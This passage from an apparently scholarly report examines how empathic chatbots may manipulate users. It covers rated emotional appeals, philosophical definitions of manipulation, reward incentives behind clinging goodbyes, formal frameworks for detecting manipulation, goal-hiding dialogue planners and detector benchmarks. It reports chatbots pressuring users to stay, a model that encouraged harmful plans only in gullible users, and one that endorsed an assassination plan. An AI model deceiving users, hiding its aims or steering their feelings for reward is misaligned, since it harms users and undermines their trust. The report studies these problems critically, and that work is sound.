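- Proportion is whether the strength of the appeal matches the severity of the situation that the context gives evidence for, also from 1 to 5.
- Social acceptability is whether the appeal is acceptable under social and cultural norms, on the same scale.

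Finally, they rated how justified the appeal was overall, again from 1 to 5.

The dataset has 1,176 pairs of arguments and contexts. The original material came from British parliamentary debates in 2025 about wars and migration, and from Wikipedia passages on questions such as whether to ban animal testing. Language models added emotional appeals to neutral arguments. They also altered contexts, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet, or by making a harm less likely. Half the arguments and half the contexts were synthetic.

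Five crowdworkers rated each pair. To reduce noise, Chen and Eger kept only the three in each group who agreed most with the others about overall justification, and took the majority score. They then excluded the pairs in which the majority saw no clear emotional appeal, which left 1,028.

### What the annotators cared about

Scores on the four criteria correlated with one another (0.52 to 0.73) and with overall justification (0.59 to 0.78). People seem to have formed one general impression of an appeal and applied it to every question, so the scores are a poor guide to what exactly is wrong with it.

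The first column of figures below shows how strongly each criterion predicted overall justification with the other criteria held constant. The remaining columns are rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order of the items. They compare the annotators with each other, and then two language models' predictions with the annotators' final scores.

| Criterion | Weight in overall score | Between annotators | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
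|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical support | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Fit | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Proportion | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Social acceptability | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Overall justification | – | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Social acceptability and proportion mattered most. Chen and Eger also found that appeals without logical support still averaged between 2.4 and 2.7 for overall justification, which they think complicates the first definition. But the annotation instructions partly explain both results, because they based the overall score on fit, proportion and social acceptability and omitted logical support. The low weight for logical support is therefore not good evidence that people consider logic unimportant.

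The weights also varied with the emotion. For guilt, proportion was the strongest predictor and social acceptability made no measurable difference. For anger, social acceptability had a weight of 0.60 and proportion only 0.14. This suggests that people judge angry appeals more by whether the anger is socially acceptable than by whether it is proportionate to the injury. That is a problem for automating Brinton's tests, because the user's justified anger might score badly in a workplace where nobody criticises the boss.

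Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in emotional strength, and the stronger appeal was scored as less justified in only 20.7% of them. A limit on intensity alone would therefore block many appeals that people consider justified. When annotators found an appeal out of proportion, the scores were lower if they blamed an unreliable source than if they blamed, for instance, an exaggerated harm.

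Chen and Eger describe the two models' agreement with people as weak, even after repeated improvements to the prompts. But the annotators also agreed weakly with each other. All three gave the same overall score to only 13.4% of the items, although the researchers had selected them for agreement. The low correlations may therefore reflect unreliable scores as well as poor predictions, and a larger model might not do much better. GPT-5.4-mini's result for social acceptability does look like a weakness, since DeepSeek did far better on the same scores.

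An agent that checked its own appeals against such predictions would often be wrong. Chen and Eger hope better predictors could help systems write emotional arguments without fallacies, but they acknowledge that others could misuse the data to make emotional arguments more persuasive.

### One fear appeal in two contexts

One argument in the dataset is a mild appeal to fear: highly capable planning systems need additional checks because they might make plans that treat humans as competitors for limited resources. Annotators scored it against two contexts. Both describe goals that an AI might rationally pursue, such as acquiring resources or preserving itself, and that could bring it into competition with humans. The only difference is one phrase, which attributes these goals to "almost any" AI in one context and to "very few" in the other.

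| Score | "Almost any" AI | "Very few" AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the appeal | 2 | 2 |
| Logical support | 3 | 1 |
| Fit | 5 | 1 |
| Proportion | 5 | 1 |
| Social acceptability | 5 | 3 |
| Overall justification | 5 | 1 |

The appeal is the same in both contexts, so a filter that used only the agent's words would classify it the same way both times. The lower scores for logical support and proportion make sense because the danger is much less likely in the second context.

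The fall in fit from 5 to 1 is harder to defend. Fear is the right type of emotion even for an unlikely danger, so this score should have changed little. The annotators seem to have let their overall impression affect it. An overall score of 1 also seems harsh for such a mild warning, since even a rare AI of this kind could do serious harm. The weakness of the high scores is that they rest on a passage that cites no source, because annotators had to judge the appeal by the context alone and ignore anything else they knew.

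### What the scores leave out

Whoever supplies the context can largely determine the score. Chen and Eger acknowledge that their method does not check whether the context is true or complete, and suggest adding fact-checking and a search for missing information. These checks would catch invented stories like those in the wildlife experiment, but would be less useful against a speaker who tells the truth for a hidden reason.

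Suppose the recruiter's chatbot tells the user that three people who worked for her boss went on long-term sick leave, and that she could be next. If this is true, fear suits the situation, the wording is restrained and the warning is socially acceptable. The appeal might score 5 on every emotional criterion, because none of them measures what the speaker stands to gain. An annotator might treat the recruiter's fee as a reason to distrust the source, but only if the context included it.

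The method also requires a claim to assess, and comforting replies often contain none. An agent that says "I'm so sorry, that sounds humiliating" is not asking the user to believe or do anything. Chen and Eger chose passages that contain a claim, so their results do not cover replies like this.

Some comfort contains an argument. Brinton points out that Seneca and Plutarch advised people to get rid of anger by fixing their attention on certain thoughts, and that this is as much pathotic argument as stirring up anger is. If a chatbot tells a user that her boss was probably under pressure himself, it gives her a reason to be less angry, and she can ask whether the claim is true and how much it excuses. An employer's chatbot that told every upset employee the same thing, without evidence, would fail Brinton's tests. But if a chatbot kept her talking until two in the morning with nothing but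 kind words, even one whose operator charged by the hour, the tests would not apply, because it would have made no argument.

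## What makes an influence manipulative

We need a criterion for judging influence that contains no argument. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly for dealings between people. Each explains some cases well but gets others wrong.

### Getting around reason

On one view, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. The clearest example would be a subliminal message saying "Drink Coke" that worked the way people commonly suppose. It would send viewers to the fridge without any thought, and almost everyone would readily call this manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition is too strict to cover everyday cases. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, for example, she still deliberates, and her guilt is one of the things she weighs.

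A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what he is usually like, yet few people would call this manipulation. If we treat emotions as part of reason, we have to say which emotional appeals are reasonable, which is what the criterion was meant to help us decide.

Manipulation can also work through good reasoning. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment but notices that voters do. She wins the election by giving them good arguments for protecting it, a plan that depends on the voters reasoning well.

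### Trickery and pressure

In 1996, Noggle proposed that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the model manipulator on this view, because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy.

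Noggle judges an attempt to influence someone by the influencer's own standards. On this view, if a friend sincerely but wrongly thinks Tonya's street is dangerous and frightens her into moving, the friend is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which only the quality of the resulting belief or emotion matters.

In Klenk's counterexample, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If he means it, her belief is true and her fear fits the situation, but the threat is plainly emotional blackmail.

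Mark's case easily fits accounts based on pressure, on which making it worse for someone to refuse is manipulation if it falls short of coercion. But Iago puts no pressure on Othello, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Some pressure also seems innocent. A friend who truthfully says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding makes it harder to stay away, but she is telling you something you ought to consider.

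Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle argued more recently, in 2025, that both induce a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment. This account fits a parent who buys the phone just to stop the nagging and immediately regrets it. It fits Carola less well, because she makes no obvious mistake if she eats a bad lunch to keep her husband from hurting himself.

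### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Covertness would neatly separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. The definition also explains why people worry about companies that know far more about their users than the users know about them. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them.

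Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is often perfectly visible. In one example, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. The employee drinks in front of this rival, offers drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. In another, a marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

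Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that someone who sees the influence either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and simply acts for bad reasons. This reply seems strained in Zaire's case, because nobody has taken away any of her options, and "acting for bad reasons" leaves out the company's efforts to make her act that way.

Klenk also objects that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes it depend on whether the victim notices. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, then on Susser and colleagues' view the salesman has only tried to manipulate him. We can still condemn the attempt, as we do attempted fraud. But if manipulation disappears once users notice it, a company could claim to have solved the problem by educating its users, without changing anything it does to them.

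Still, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats hiddenness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. An influencer acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

- He aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- He disregards whether this method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

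This account covers Iago, Mark, the baby advertisements and the insincere politician, who would have dropped her good arguments if bad ones had won more votes. It doesn't require malice or even awareness, so it also fits people who sulk or charm out of habit. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. On this account, influence can be emotional without being manipulative, because a display of emotion can reveal a reason, as when the friend with the wedding shows you how much your absence would hurt her.

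*Interpersonal Manipulation* adds a counterfactual test, under which an influence is manipulative if the influencer would have kept the same method even if it had not revealed reasons. The paper also counts an influence as manipulative whenever the method fails to reveal reasons. This addition looks like a mistake, because a doctor who tries hard to explain a treatment but explains it badly would count as a manipulator.

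The bigger worry is that Klenk's account is too broad. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level because children take what is in front of them meets both conditions, and so might a parent hurrying a toddler into a coat. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral term and thinks context determines when it is wrong. This report defines manipulation as wrongful, so indifference can be only part of what makes an influence manipulative.

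### Carrying the question over to AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it to. They organise the question around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find a problem with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from the system's decisions through the things they affect to the reward. If one of these paths runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change it. For a companion app that earns reward for time spent, the path might be

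goodbye message → user's guilt or curiosity → extra minutes → reward

A system's incentive to manipulate grows with its power over people and with the period over which it maximises reward. A recommender system cannot get someone addicted with a single video, but it might over months. An incentive alone doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Conversely, an untrained system that produces messages at random could send a manipulative one by chance.

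Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. The Zaire case is again a problem for the claim about coercion. It is also unclear what users would need to know, since they might know that they are talking to an AI but not how the company trained it or what its reward was.

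Harm is hard to establish, even though it seems easier to define than manipulation. An action harms someone if she would have been better off without it, but this is difficult to judge because people's moods and preferences change anyway. To tell whether a companion app made a user more withdrawn, researchers would have to estimate how withdrawn she would have become without the app, or with a competitor's. They would also have to decide which changes are bad, and people disagree about that.

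Some researchers avoid these judgments by classifying all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues reject this because it would count a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more as manipulative. It would also count every agent designed to comfort people. One technical remedy they describe is to train a system as if its outputs had no effect on part of the user's state, such as her mood, so that it never learns to steer that part. This does not suit empathic agents well, because ignoring their effect on moods would make it hard for them to learn to console anyone.

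### What intent can mean for a trained system

A chatbot may not have intentions in the way a human manipulator does. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a definition that does not require a mind: a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They aim to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, and they stress that designers remain responsible either way.

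Ashton has proposed four conditions for a system to intend a result: it had alternatives, it could observe whether the result occurred, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and it benefited from the result. A companion app that discourages goodbyes could easily meet three of these. It could have said good night, it can register whether the user stayed, and it received reward when the user did. Foresight is harder to establish because nobody can directly observe whether a language model predicted the effect of its action.

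Another approach is to test whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose a developer retrained the app with users who always leave at once, whatever it says. If the clinging messages disappeared, this would be good evidence that the app had sent them because they kept users from leaving. The model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful plans only in gullible users, which shows that its behaviour similarly depended on what was rewarded.

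Such a test shows that training favoured the messages for their effect, but not that the model plans anything when it writes one. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* suggests why planning may not matter. On the indifference view it presents, a website's design can have the function of influencing people in a certain way even if no individual, company or machine intended that outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists other options, such as saying that algorithms manipulate only in a loose sense, or attributing the manipulation to careless designers. For chatbots, I think function and the designers' care are the most useful criteria, because outsiders can investigate both. They can ask what the training rewarded, and whether the developer ever checked that the messages gave users a reason to stay.

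### One goodbye in three settings

Suppose a user says good night to a chatbot and it replies, "I'd be sad to see you go." The words are the same in three settings:

- Paid: the operator earns money for every minute, has trained the chatbot to prolong conversations, and has not told her so.
- Danger: she hinted earlier that she might harm herself. The operator, which gains nothing from longer conversations, has trained the chatbot to keep such users talking until they accept help.
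- Role-play: she asked the chatbot to play a lonely lighthouse keeper, and her character, a sailor, is leaving the island. The training rewarded following such requests, not longer conversations.

The table applies each criterion. Carroll and colleagues' covertness falls under hidden influence.

| Criterion | Paid | Danger | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses her reasoning entirely | No | No | No |
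| Tricks her into a faulty belief or emotion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Puts pressure on her | Mildly | Mildly | Only on the sailor |
| Hides the influence or its aim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disregards whether she sees a reason | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, but harmlessly |
| Incentive to keep her talking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intent to keep her talking | Yes, if training favoured the sentence for its effect | Yes, on the same condition | No |
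| Harms her | Probably | Probably helps | No |

The role-play changes almost every verdict. The lighthouse keeper says the sentence, so it gives the user no false belief about the chatbot, and she set up the scene herself. Even if the chatbot, like a sad song, has no concern with her reasons, she asked to feel something. But this depends on both of them keeping to the fiction. If she writes that she really has to sleep now and the lighthouse keeper keeps pleading, the verdicts move towards those in the paid setting. And if an operator charges by the minute for role-play, the user's request does not excuse a character designed to increase her bill.

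The paid setting and the dangerous one are surprisingly similar. In both, the sentence suggests a sadness that the chatbot probably doesn't feel, makes leaving slightly awkward and doesn't state the real aim. Only harm clearly distinguishes them, because most of the philosophical criteria concern the method, and the operator who wants to save the user's life uses the same method as the one who wants her money.

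One response is that the chatbot does manipulate the user in danger, but the stakes justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Irving manipulates Tonya to keep her from going back to an abusive partner. His manipulation may be right on balance, but it would have been better to find another way. The chatbot could do so by saying, "What you told me earlier sounded serious. Please call this number before you log off." This states the chatbot's aim, claims no feelings and gives the user a reason of her own to stay.

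### Aim, openness and the user's interests

If that is the right lesson, good aims, openness and regard for the user's interests might together separate empathy from manipulation. Farina gives a human example in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*. You have told a friend you would like to run regularly but not alone. One morning she texts to invite you for a run, and you go. She has influenced you, but you know what she is doing and why, and the goal is your own. Carroll and colleagues' point about knowing assent supports the same position.

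None of the three is enough by itself. The baby advertisements are open about their aim, and the cafeteria manager has the children's interests at heart. The combination is much more convincing, but the user has to be able to judge what she is assenting to, and Farina's main argument casts doubt on this. It runs as follows:

1. A properly designed AI system can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
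2. Emotions influence practical deliberation, in which people check their motives against their beliefs, desires and values.
3. So such a system can interfere with practical deliberation.
4. Practical deliberation is what justifies calling someone an autonomous agent.
5. So such a system can restrict autonomous agency.

Farina thinks present systems often know too little about people's emotions to manipulate them efficiently, and that fixing this will produce systems that know too much. The most troubling possibility is that an agent could influence the values a person accepts as her own. She might then sincerely approve of that influence, judging it by values it had shaped.

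The argument shows what a system could do, but not that accurate emotion recognition by itself restricts anyone's agency. Farina accepts that recognition can help people, for example by warning them about an emotion they want to control. Manipulation doesn't always require recognition either, since the most effective goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments used no information about the user. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether a technology reduces their autonomy.

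A partial safeguard is to ask people before the influence begins. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and respect the answer. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier answer seems more valuable for an empathic agent, because the agent has had less opportunity to shape it. Carroll and colleagues warn that platforms have a conflict of interest, since some users will ask for less of what the platform sells.

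### Is a show of feeling already a deception?

If an empathic display were itself deceptive, good aims would not be enough to keep it from being manipulative. Bhat and Long (2025) come close to this position in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*. They define emotional plausibility as the illusion that a system understands the user emotionally, and emotional truth as the user's recognition that the system is not sentient. A design that produces the illusion without supporting the recognition creates what they call "affective misinformation", which can mislead people even if every factual statement is correct.

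They base this partly on an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika in early 2025. One of the two researchers sent each system the same ten prompts, ranging from a question about the weather to "I'm feeling lonely", and looked for features that encourage people to see a mind behind the text. These included warm phrases, personal names and replies that appear gradually, as if someone were typing. Claude, for example, answered a lonely user with "I'm here for you" and told her that she mattered.

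The audit shows that such features were common, but it does not show what users believed as a result. Bhat and Long say it was not meant to establish causes. They also call the illusion a deliberate design strategy, which is hard to establish from the interfaces alone. Their claim that gradual typing is an artificial effect, because the system has the whole reply almost at once, is also doubtful. Language models generate text piece by piece, and an interface may be showing each piece as it arrives.

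Defenders of empathic AI can reply by citing experiments by Inzlicht and colleagues, in which people rated the AI's messages above the human ones even when they knew which were which. If people still take comfort when they know an AI wrote the words, the comfort does not depend on a lie about who wrote them. People also cry at plays without being deceived, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives drama as a case where playing on emotions may not be wrong at all.

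This reply is partly right, but an audience at a play doesn't usually make decisions based on what the characters feel, while a user might stay up late to avoid making a chatbot sad. A user can also know that something is an AI without grasping that it may not care. Bhat and Long cite a study in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Rubin and colleagues' label experiments suggest that false beliefs can add to the comfort, even if they don't account for all of it.

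I think the objection holds for some empathic sentences but not others. "That must have been hard" is about the user and may well be true, but "I'd be sad to see you go" is a claim about the chatbot that there is little reason to believe. Outside fiction, a designer could keep the first kind of sentence and drop the second, though the chatbot would seem somewhat less warm. Bhat and Long's own position allows this, since they accept that emotional resonance can make systems more usable, provided that the design also makes clear what the system is. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. By such a standard, a polite "I'd be sad to see you go" could be acceptable from a host but not from a chatbot.

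### A matter of degree

A third group of philosophers doubts that a clear line separates manipulation from other influence. In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen argues that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases of manipulation. The relevant features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the person does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient. Cohen also thinks that much manipulation is harmless or even good, such as putting an insecure guest at ease.

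The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of a particular relationship. On this view, context matters a great deal. A companion app's customers might expect some affection when they log off. The same affection would be bizarre from a bank's chatbot when a customer tries to close her account, and worse from a therapy app that had promised to help its users rely on it less.

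Klenk thinks instead that an influence either is manipulative or isn't, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees. The difference may matter little to a chatbot designer, because both views require judging how bad a given message is in its setting. A more serious objection to the view that manipulation itself comes in degrees is that an operator could exploit the vagueness by defending each small step, from a fond goodbye to a sad one to a plea, as hardly different from the last.

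Some cases are clear despite the vague boundaries. The chatbot in the paid setting has nearly all of Cohen's features, while the lighthouse keeper has almost none. Anne Barnhill, who has also written about defining manipulation, suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. For the paid goodbye, the complaint would be that the operator hid how it makes money and used an insincere show of sadness to make more. The operator would have to answer that complaint whichever theory of manipulation is right.

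## How manipulation in a dialogue can be detected

People have to notice manipulation before they can complain about it. A user of a paid agent sees one affectionate goodbye, while a regulator might have a million transcripts containing similar sentences. Some researchers try to detect manipulation by modelling what each party believes at every step of a conversation. Others use language models to look for it in transcripts or recordings.

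### Argument graphs with strengths and beliefs

Brännström and colleagues took the modelling approach in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, using graphs in which arguments support or attack one another. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 for how strong it is on its own, and other arguments then raise or lower its strength. A poster on the same work, *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction* by Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, gives an example calculation that adds the strengths of an argument's supporters to its base score and subtracts the strengths of its attackers.

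The framework then adds each party's beliefs. A belief in an argument counts as a further argument supporting it, and a disbelief counts as one attacking it. If someone disbelieves a link, the framework removes it from that person's version of the graph. Two people can therefore hear the same conversation and differ on how strong its arguments are.

The poster's small example uses letters, but it could describe the sale of a house. The seller says a famous architect designed the house. This suggests that it is well built, and so worth the price. The buyer believes all of this. The seller knows the architect did not design it, and does not think a famous architect would make a house well built. Each belief or disbelief has a weight of 0.2.

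| Argument | Base score | Strength for the buyer | Strength for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous architect designed the house | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The house is well built | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| The house is worth the price | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The case for the price is 0.6 stronger for the buyer than for the seller because of the lie about the architect and the link the seller rejects. Some of the strengths exceed 1, which the framework's definition does not allow, so a working version would need a cap or a different calculation.

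Three rules determine how beliefs change from one step to the next. In the notation, *Bᵗ*(*p*) means that a person believes *p* at step *t*, → is an attack and ⇒ is a support:

- Attack: *Bᵗ*(*p*) ∧ *Bᵗ*(*p* → *q*) ∧ not *Bᵗ*(*r* ⇒ *q*) ⊃ ¬*Bᵗ⁺¹*(*q*). If she believes *p*, believes that it attacks *q* and believes in no support for *q*, she will disbelieve *q* at the next step.
- Support: *Bᵗ*(*p*) ∧ *Bᵗ*(*p* ⇒ *q*) ∧ not *Bᵗ*(*r* → *q*) ⊃ *Bᵗ⁺¹*(*q*). If she believes *p*, believes that it supports *q* and believes in no attack on *q*, she will believe *q* at the next step.
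- Inertia: a belief that nothing changes carries over.

These rules make people rather stubborn. Someone who believes in both a support link and an attack link keeps her earlier view, because neither of the first two rules applies. She does so even if she rejects the supporting argument, since the rules depend only on whether she believes in the link. For example, a buyer who thinks a good survey would show the house to be sound would go on believing it sound after seeing a crack in the wall, even though she knows nobody has done a survey.

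### Three conditions for manipulation

The framework also defines honesty. A speaker is truthful about an argument if she believes it, lies if she disbelieves it, and bluffs if she does neither. But dishonesty is not a condition for manipulation, only a possible way of achieving it. The three conditions are:

- Belief change: the strength of an argument crosses a threshold, so that the person goes from disbelieving it to believing it or the reverse.
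- Intent: at one step, the agent believes that the person will believe the argument at the next.
- Concealment: the agent's argument affects the conclusion only through at least one other argument. The person believes in every link of the chain but not in a direct link from the agent's argument to the conclusion.

If all three hold for the same argument, Brännström and colleagues call it successful manipulation. They demonstrate this with the chatbot that encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen, the same conversation that C-MT's emotion rules judged. It contains four arguments:

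- *purpose*: the man thinks it is his purpose to assassinate the Queen.
- *wise*: the chatbot calls this very wise, which supports *purpose*.
- *why*: the man asks why, which the framework treats as an attack on *wise*.
- *trained*: the chatbot says that he is very well trained, which attacks *why*.

All four have a base score of 0.3, and the threshold is also 0.3.

| Step | Move | What the man believes | Strength of *purpose* for him | Result |
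|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He states *purpose* | Disbelieves *purpose* and *wise* | 0.2 | He is lying |
| 1 | Chatbot states *wise* | Believes *wise*, still disbelieves *purpose* | 0.2 | Chatbot is lying, and his belief in *wise* changes |
| 2 | He asks *why* | Believes *purpose*, *wise* and *why* | 0.8 | He is truthful, and his belief in *purpose* changes |
| 3 | Chatbot states *trained* | Believes *purpose*, *why* and *trained*, disbelieves *wise* | 0.4 | Chatbot is bluffing, conceals *trained* and intends him to believe *wise* |
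| 4–5 | Both end the conversation | Believes *purpose*, *wise* and *trained*, disbelieves *why* | 0.8 | His belief in *wise* returns, which is successful manipulation |

The abstract does not give the weight of a belief in this example, but 0.1 reproduces every figure if new links take effect one step later and no strength falls below zero. At step 0, his disbelief lowers *purpose* from 0.3 to 0.2. At step 2, the strength of *wise* is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so that of *purpose* is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. At step 3, the question reduces *wise* to zero, so *purpose* falls to 0.4. Once *trained* defeats the question, *wise* recovers and *purpose* returns to 0.8.

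The framework classifies the man's opening statement as a lie because the example assumes that he did not believe it yet. This classification is odd, since he later tried to carry out the plan.

A bigger problem is that the belief-change rules do not produce the last row. At step 3, the man believes *why* and believes that it attacks *wise*, so he should still disbelieve *wise* at step 4. By then he has stopped believing *why*, but no rule restores *wise*, and inertia preserves his disbelief. The restored belief is in the example only because Brännström and colleagues added it. Without it, *wise* would have a strength of 0.2, and the framework would detect no successful manipulation in the example. Dung's method would restore *wise* automatically, just as it restored the conclusion that Ralph is fishing. Brännström and colleagues plan to study rules for this kind of defence.

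Even with the last row as published, the verdict applies to the compliment, not the plan. The most dangerous change happens at step 2, when the man starts to believe in his purpose. This change does not count as manipulation because *wise* directly supports *purpose*, so the chatbot has concealed nothing in the formal sense.

### A counsellor who fails and a plea that passes

Almost any argument with more than one step meets the concealment condition. A maths teacher who proves a theorem through an intermediate result intends her students to believe the theorem, and they may follow each step without seeing how the first relates to the last. If they are convinced, she has met all three conditions.

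A tactful counsellor could also count as manipulative under the framework's definition. Suppose the user with the resignation letter does not believe she can leave it until morning. Telling her to wait would start an argument, so the counsellor instead reminds her, truthfully, that two colleagues texted her after the meeting to say her boss was out of order. She concludes that her colleagues still respect her, and then that the letter can wait, as the counsellor expected. This meets the definition because the counsellor intended to change her belief and did so through an intermediate step, even though she only drew sensible conclusions from a true statement.

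A recruiter could use true statements in the same pattern to get her to resign tonight. The framework would treat the two cases alike because it has no term for harm or for the person's interests.

It would also miss emotional pressure that changes no belief. Suppose a user tells her companion app she has to sleep, and it answers "Please don't go" every time she tries to leave. She knows throughout that it is a program and that she should be in bed, but she stays because leaving feels rude. Some people stayed for the same reason when the companion Jessie begged them not to go. C-MT could at least represent the change in her feelings.

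Brännström and colleagues also describe another kind of concealment, which seems more useful. An agent can manipulate a person partly by keeping her from learning an argument that she would accept as support for a conclusion. In the paid goodbye, the chatbot hides the operator's charge for every minute, which the user would treat as a reason to log off. If the test for manipulation required this kind of concealment, the maths teacher would not count as manipulative, and neither would the counsellor unless she had held back something relevant.

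An investigator would still have to know what the agent was holding back and why. In the framework, outsiders can observe the arguments but not the beliefs, so the researchers supplied the beliefs of both the man and the chatbot. A language model has no list of beliefs to consult, so an investigator would have to rely on what its training rewarded.

### Delaying a sensitive question

The same group has also designed agents to hide a goal. *A Formal Framework for Deceptive Topic Planning in Information-Seeking Dialogues* (Brännström, Dignum and Nieves, 2023) describes an agent that seeks information a person is not yet willing to share and postpones the sensitive topic until the person seems ready.

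One example is a software assistant that is meant to ask an elderly person about loneliness. Primary care nurses often begin with lighter subjects to build trust, so the assistant starts with the grandchildren. It gives each topic a willingness score from 0 to 1 and represents the topics as arguments that raise or lower one another's scores. If something the person says relates to both the grandchildren and loneliness, the assistant infers that the two topics are connected. It then searches for a sequence of topics that leads to loneliness without ever lowering the person's estimated willingness to discuss it.

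The assistant may open a topic only if the topic's score lies within a set interval. In *Goal-Hiding Information-Seeking Dialogues*, a poster by Brännström, Dignum and Nieves on the same framework, the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.7. The lower limit protects people from questions they do not want, and the upper limit is meant to keep the assistant from promoting a topic too much. Taken literally, the upper limit would also stop the assistant from asking about grandchildren whom the person very much wants to talk about.

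The 2023 abstract calls the method deceptive in its title and a type of deceptive strategy in its text. The titles of the poster and of the 2025 journal article that Brännström lists use "goal-hiding" instead. The change of name doesn't settle whether the method is tact or manipulation.

A dialogue planner that leads up to a sensitive question through other topics would choose the same topics whether the delay was tactful or manipulative. The delay is tactful if the person could have guessed the purpose and can easily refuse the question when it comes. Patients, for example, expect nurses to ask about their health, including things that are hard to discuss. A companion app that chats with a woman about her grandchildren gives no hint that such a question is coming, and she might have said less about them if she had known where the conversation was going. If the app passes her answer on to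 a company that sells to lonely people, the delay is a way of getting round a refusal.

The assistant could tell the user at the start that it will ask some personal questions later and that she can skip any of them. It could still wait for a good moment to ask them. The framework has no such step, and its willingness scores only estimate what she would accept and don't amount to her permission.

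Brännström and colleagues ask whether the same representation could detect when others hide their goals. In the poster, they suggest using it to find social media users with harmful hidden goals. A detector that looked only for a gradual approach to a sensitive topic would also flag the nurses who inspired the method.

### Detectors that read the words

Most detectors work from the transcript and don't track beliefs. The best-known dataset, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), contains 4,000 fictional dialogues from film scripts, labelled for the presence of manipulation, the technique used and the vulnerability it targets. According to Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), the researchers found some of these dialogues by searching for 175 phrases such as "You are too sensitive", and others with a model trained to pick out dialogues that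 might be manipulative.

Language models did not do well on this dataset. GPT-4 Turbo classified 72.4% of dialogues correctly after seeing a few examples, and a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B reached 76.8%. Dartmouth reports that the models, especially smaller ones, tended to mistake general toxicity and foul language for manipulation.

*Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024) has a model summarise what each speaker is trying to do, then use both summaries to judge whether the dialogue is manipulative. This brought a version of GPT-4 to 72.6%, a small gain according to Chen. Because the summaries come from the same transcript, they can make an implied threat easier to spot but cannot reveal that somebody is paying for the conversation.

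Film dialogue is also a poor model of manipulation by an empathic chatbot. In the part of the dataset on which annotators agreed, shaming, accusation, intimidation and displays of anger make up about half of the technique labels. A detector trained on these examples may get better at recognising bullying but still miss affectionate manipulation, such as a commercial chatbot's reply to a user who says goodbye.

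### Listening for manipulation

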